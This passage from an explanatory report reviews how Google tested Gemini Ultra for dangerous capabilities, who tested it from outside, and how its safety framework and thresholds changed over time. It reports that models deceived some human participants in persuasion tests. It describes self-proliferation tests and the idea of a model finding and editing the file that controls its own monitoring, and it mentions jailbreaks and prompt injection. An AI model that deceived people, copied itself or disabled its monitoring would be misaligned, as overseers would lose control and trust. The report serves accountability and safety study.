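Hassabis said on 26 February that images of people could be back within a few weeks, but it took about six months. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced their return with a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying users and in English. Google cited "improved evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles", but again published no results with the announcement. It continued to rule out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) noted that free users still could not make pictures of people in October.

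Google has since described its safety policies more broadly, as guiding "multi-modal outputs", which would include pictures (Google, 2026). It also describes large-scale evaluations and red-teaming of both models and products. It lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information as key areas. A historically inaccurate picture of a Viking would not clearly fall under any of them.

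## Did Ultra have dangerous capabilities, and who outside Google checked?

Content-safety tests measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Google also tested the Gemini models for dangerous capabilities, to find out how much damage they could help someone do if their safety training failed. A model that refuses to give harmful answers may still have the knowledge to give them, and users often find ways around refusals.

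Google found that the models were weak at most of the dangerous tasks it tested. But the updated technical report covers all five areas in a single table, with a few sentences on each and no scores.

### The five areas

To test cyberattack skills, Google used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find hidden text. It gave the models a Bash shell, a program that runs typed commands, so they could attempt the attacks. Gemini Advanced and Gemini API Ultra solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with longer exploration and planning. Google also tested whether they could find vulnerabilities in source code and identify changes that fixed security problems, and their accuracy on both tasks was "notably low". Real break-ins tend to take many steps, so the weakness in planning is probably better evidence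 of the risk than the success on easy challenges.

In the persuasion and deception tests, Pro and Ultra held one-on-one conversations with human participants. The models deceived or influenced some of them, though Google called the overall results mixed. This is the least reassuring of the five summaries, and it is hard to interpret because Google gave neither the models' success rate nor a human rate for comparison.

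Self-proliferation is a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help, for example by earning money and renting computers for copies of itself. Google built agents, programs that let a model take one action after another toward a goal, and gave them difficult tasks that involved acquiring resources or improving themselves. The agents were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks. Google did not say which tasks they came closer to completing.

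Google tested Pro and Ultra for situational awareness by checking whether they could reason about the computer system around them and change it when they had an incentive to do so. A model with this ability might find and edit the file that controls its own monitoring. Without hints, the models generally failed to notice such opportunities. Google did not report how they did with hints, which a malicious user could easily supply.

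The fifth area was information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and hazards. Google asked the models 50 adversarial questions in each of the biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Experts judged the answers, including how accurate they were and how much a non-expert could do with them. For chemical hazards, Google asked more than 360 closed questions and marked the answers without human raters. It also set multiple-choice questions in the other three fields. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide CBRN information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

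The expert ratings are stronger evidence than the closed questions, because a dangerous answer has to be both correct and usable. Closed questions mostly measure knowledge that a chemistry teacher would also need. But a model can look harmless in the expert ratings by refusing to answer. Google did not report how often the models refused these questions, or whether their answers went beyond what a person could find with a search engine.

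### When Google ran the tests and published the results

Google gave no dates for these tests. In its summary, it promised more detail in an "upcoming paper". That paper appeared in March 2024, so Google must have written the summary before then, and it may well have had the results by launch day.

Google also didn't always make clear which version of Ultra it tested. It named Gemini Advanced only for the cyberattack challenges and the chemical questions. For the persuasion, self-proliferation and situational awareness tests, it wrote only "Pro and Ultra models", which could mean the chatbot version, the developer version or both.

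The March paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, found no strong dangerous capabilities in the first-generation Gemini models but reported early warning signs. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) write in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the research particularly emphasized autonomous agents. The research included ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and expert forecasts of future capabilities.

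Such estimates are useful because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. If an attack takes ten steps, a model that completes eight and a model that gets stuck on the first both fail, but the model that completes eight may need only a modest improvement to succeed. Google's one-table summary rarely lets readers tell such models apart. The fuller account came out after subscribers had been using Ultra for weeks.

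### The outside testers

In 2023, Google began working with a few independent groups, which it did not name. It chose them for their expertise in autonomous replication, cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and risks to society such as bias and false information. These areas came from the White House commitments, a US executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at a UK summit in November 2023.

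The outside groups designed their own tests, wrote their own prompts and reported independently, though Google gave each one guidance on what to cover and made its own experts available to help. Their work included both structured tests and open-ended attempts to make the model misbehave.

The groups had more limited, "black-box" access to a December 2023 checkpoint of Gemini API Ultra. They could send it prompts and read its answers through a chat window or an interface for sending prompts in bulk, and they could adjust some settings, such as the randomness of the answers. They could not examine the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), query its training data or use the base model from before post-training.

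The checkpoint had been through safety training, and its safety filters were on by default. Groups using the bulk interface could weaken or switch off some of the filters, but Google wanted most testing done with them on.

The schedule was tight, with about five and a half to ten weeks between the December checkpoint and the launch on 8 February. In that time the groups had to test for "a number of weeks" and write their reports, and Google had to fix whatever they found. Google did not say when the reports arrived or what it changed in response.

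Google did not publish the groups' reports or summarize their findings either. Readers know roughly how the groups worked but not whether they found anything alarming, and they can't ask the groups because they don't know who they are.

Google arranged separate outside testing for Gemini Advanced, the product that it actually sold in February:

- 120 invited "power users, key influencers, and thought-leaders" gave feedback through the chatbot itself and in some interviews. They covered safety, but also coding, accuracy and the chatbot's persona.
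- 50 power users, whom Google recruited through a vendor, tried out a range of areas.
- Security testers from a partner agency looked for weaknesses in the user interface and tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They also tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Google did not give their number.

The first two groups sound more like customers trying a product early than specialists in weapons or autonomous replication. The security testers had relevant skills, but their task was to break the chatbot's protections, which is only part of a dangerous-capability test. Google again published no findings.

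### From the December checkpoint to the February chatbot

The specialist groups therefore tested a different version of Ultra from the one subscribers got. How much this matters depends on the finding. The chatbot and developer versions came from the same base model, so they probably had much the same knowledge. If Ultra could not plan a long cyberattack in December, different post-training is unlikely to have made it highly skilled at this by February.

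Findings about behavior are less likely to apply to the chatbot, because it had different post-training from the December checkpoint and its own filters and tools. If a group got the checkpoint to give instructions for making a toxin, Google may have fixed the problem before launch. The chatbot might also have answered prompts that the checkpoint refused. Without the reports, outsiders can't tell which kind of finding the groups made.

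### Did a government test Ultra before its release?

The UK government probably had access to Ultra before the launch. It had set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and several AI companies had voluntarily agreed to let it test their models.

*AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), published the day Google launched Gemini Advanced, summarized a Financial Times story about friction over this arrangement. Google and other companies were reportedly urging the institute to work faster, and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. They had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of the results. A government spokesperson said testing was already under way and the government would expect companies to act on any risks before launching.

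Gale did not mention Ultra. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, on the same dispute, names Ultra among the unreleased models that AISI was testing. The institute was focusing on misuse, especially in cybersecurity and building bioweapons. Digital Watch appears to have relied on the Financial Times, as Gale did, so the two accounts are not independent.

Official statements are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. The UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024) announced on 7 March that AISI had evaluated frontier models before and after release. AISI later referred to tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed", in the singular. Neither named the model. In *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety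 practices on his blog AI Lab Watch, knew of only one recent case in which a company had given an outside evaluator access before release. He identified the company as Google DeepMind and the evaluator as AISI, and wrote that the testers of Ultra "apparently" included AISI.

Google has since come close to confirming this. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for Google DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, said the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its "most capable models", a description that fitted Ultra in the winter of 2023–24. They did not say whether the institute tested each model before its release, and neither Google nor the institute has published any results for Ultra.

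The evidence for US access is much weaker. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) dates the US government's first testing partnerships, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to 2024. Google DeepMind did not sign its own agreement until May 2026. The government may have had informal access to Ultra before then, but no public evidence suggests it did.

### Was the outside testing deep enough?

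Stein-Perlman thought it was not, because evaluators need somewhat deeper access than ordinary users will have. If evaluators can't get dangerous help from a model even with its protections removed, he argued, users with less access will probably fail too. He wanted companies to share a version without safety filters or harmlessness training, and ideally to let evaluators fine-tune it (train it further). Google did not let outside groups fine-tune Ultra, and shared it with them only after safety training.

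If an expert on biological weapons asks a model a hundred questions and it refuses them all, the expert learns that the protections work against those questions, but very little about what the model could answer without its protections. Someone who later finds a new jailbreak may get very different answers, and a thief who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

Google left the filters on because it wanted the tests to reflect what users would experience and to cover more than the model alone. That is a sensible way to test a product, and it would also be enough to test for dangerous capabilities if the protections were reliable. In early 2024 they were not, as Google's own red team had found with early versions of Ultra. In April 2024, AISI tested publicly available models across several areas of risk and found their safeguards vulnerable to "even basic 'jailbreaks'", though it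 did not name the models.

Stein-Perlman also distinguished red-teaming from model evaluation. By his rough estimate, a red-teaming expert might spend ten hours trying things out on a model, while an evaluation team uses standardized tests that took about 10,000 hours to develop. A company that has done red-teaming has therefore not necessarily done model evaluation. This objection is harder to apply to Google, which reported that its outside groups did both. Access to Ultra was also slightly less restricted than Stein-Perlman implied, since some groups could turn off some of the filters.

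There are arguments for limiting outside testing. Giving outsiders early access increases the risk of leaks, as Stein-Perlman acknowledged, and Anthropic had said that working with the evaluator METR took significant scientific and engineering support. One commenter on his post recalled someone at an AI company saying that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its models' capabilities. Even if that is true, a company's own testing does not give the public an independent check on what it reports.

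Stein-Perlman still thought Google compared well with its competitors. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but seemed to have had no special access to new models since. His post initially omitted Google's outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which he later corrected. Google had published some high-level results of that testing, but none for Ultra.

In May 2024, Stanford researchers updated an index that scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored 47 out of 100, just behind GPT-4 with 49 and well below the average of 58, according to Asia Business Daily's *‘GPT-4·Gemini Ultra’ AI Transparency Ranks Low*. The average had risen from 37 the previous October. Gemini's score suggests that Google could have disclosed more, because other developers did. But the index covers much more than safety testing, including the data that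 developers use, so the score does not show that Google was unusually secretive about dangerous capabilities.

### Google's thresholds and its later reports

Readers of the updated report also could not tell which results would have worried Google. When the company launched Ultra, it had published no capability thresholds, such as how good at hacking a model would have to be before it needed stronger protections.

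Google published its first thresholds on 17 May 2024, three days after it gave Gemini Advanced subscribers 1.5 Pro. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, as Dragan and colleagues describe it, Google identifies the minimum ability a model would need to play a role in causing severe harm, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. It tests its models often enough to get a warning before they reach that level. When a model triggers the warning, Google applies a plan to prevent theft and misuse that takes the model's benefits into account.

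The first version of the framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* counts seven capability levels. A model would reach the first autonomy level if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Google had tested Ultra for much the same ability, but the framework gave readers a stated limit to compare results with. The first version had no level for persuasion, where Ultra's results had been mixed. Google added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

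Google's later reports are more informative about thresholds, but not always prompt. According to an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and a month later published a "minimal 'model card'" with no substantive detail on outside testing. Sixty UK lawmakers signed the letter, which accused Google of breaking commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*). Google had called the model experimental, but the signatories did not accept this as an excuse. Google later said it had shared the model with AISI, but it had not done so before release.

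Google's fuller technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), states that the model reached none of the critical levels, but its cyberattack skills had improved enough for Google to start testing more often and speed up its work on protections. Google gave no comparable judgment for Ultra.

For Gemini 3, Google named some of its outside testers, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode. In April 2026, it added lower "tracked" capability levels to the framework to catch less extreme risks sooner. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a parliamentary question that referred to AISI's access to Gemini 3 before release. The minister replied that the UK government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested".
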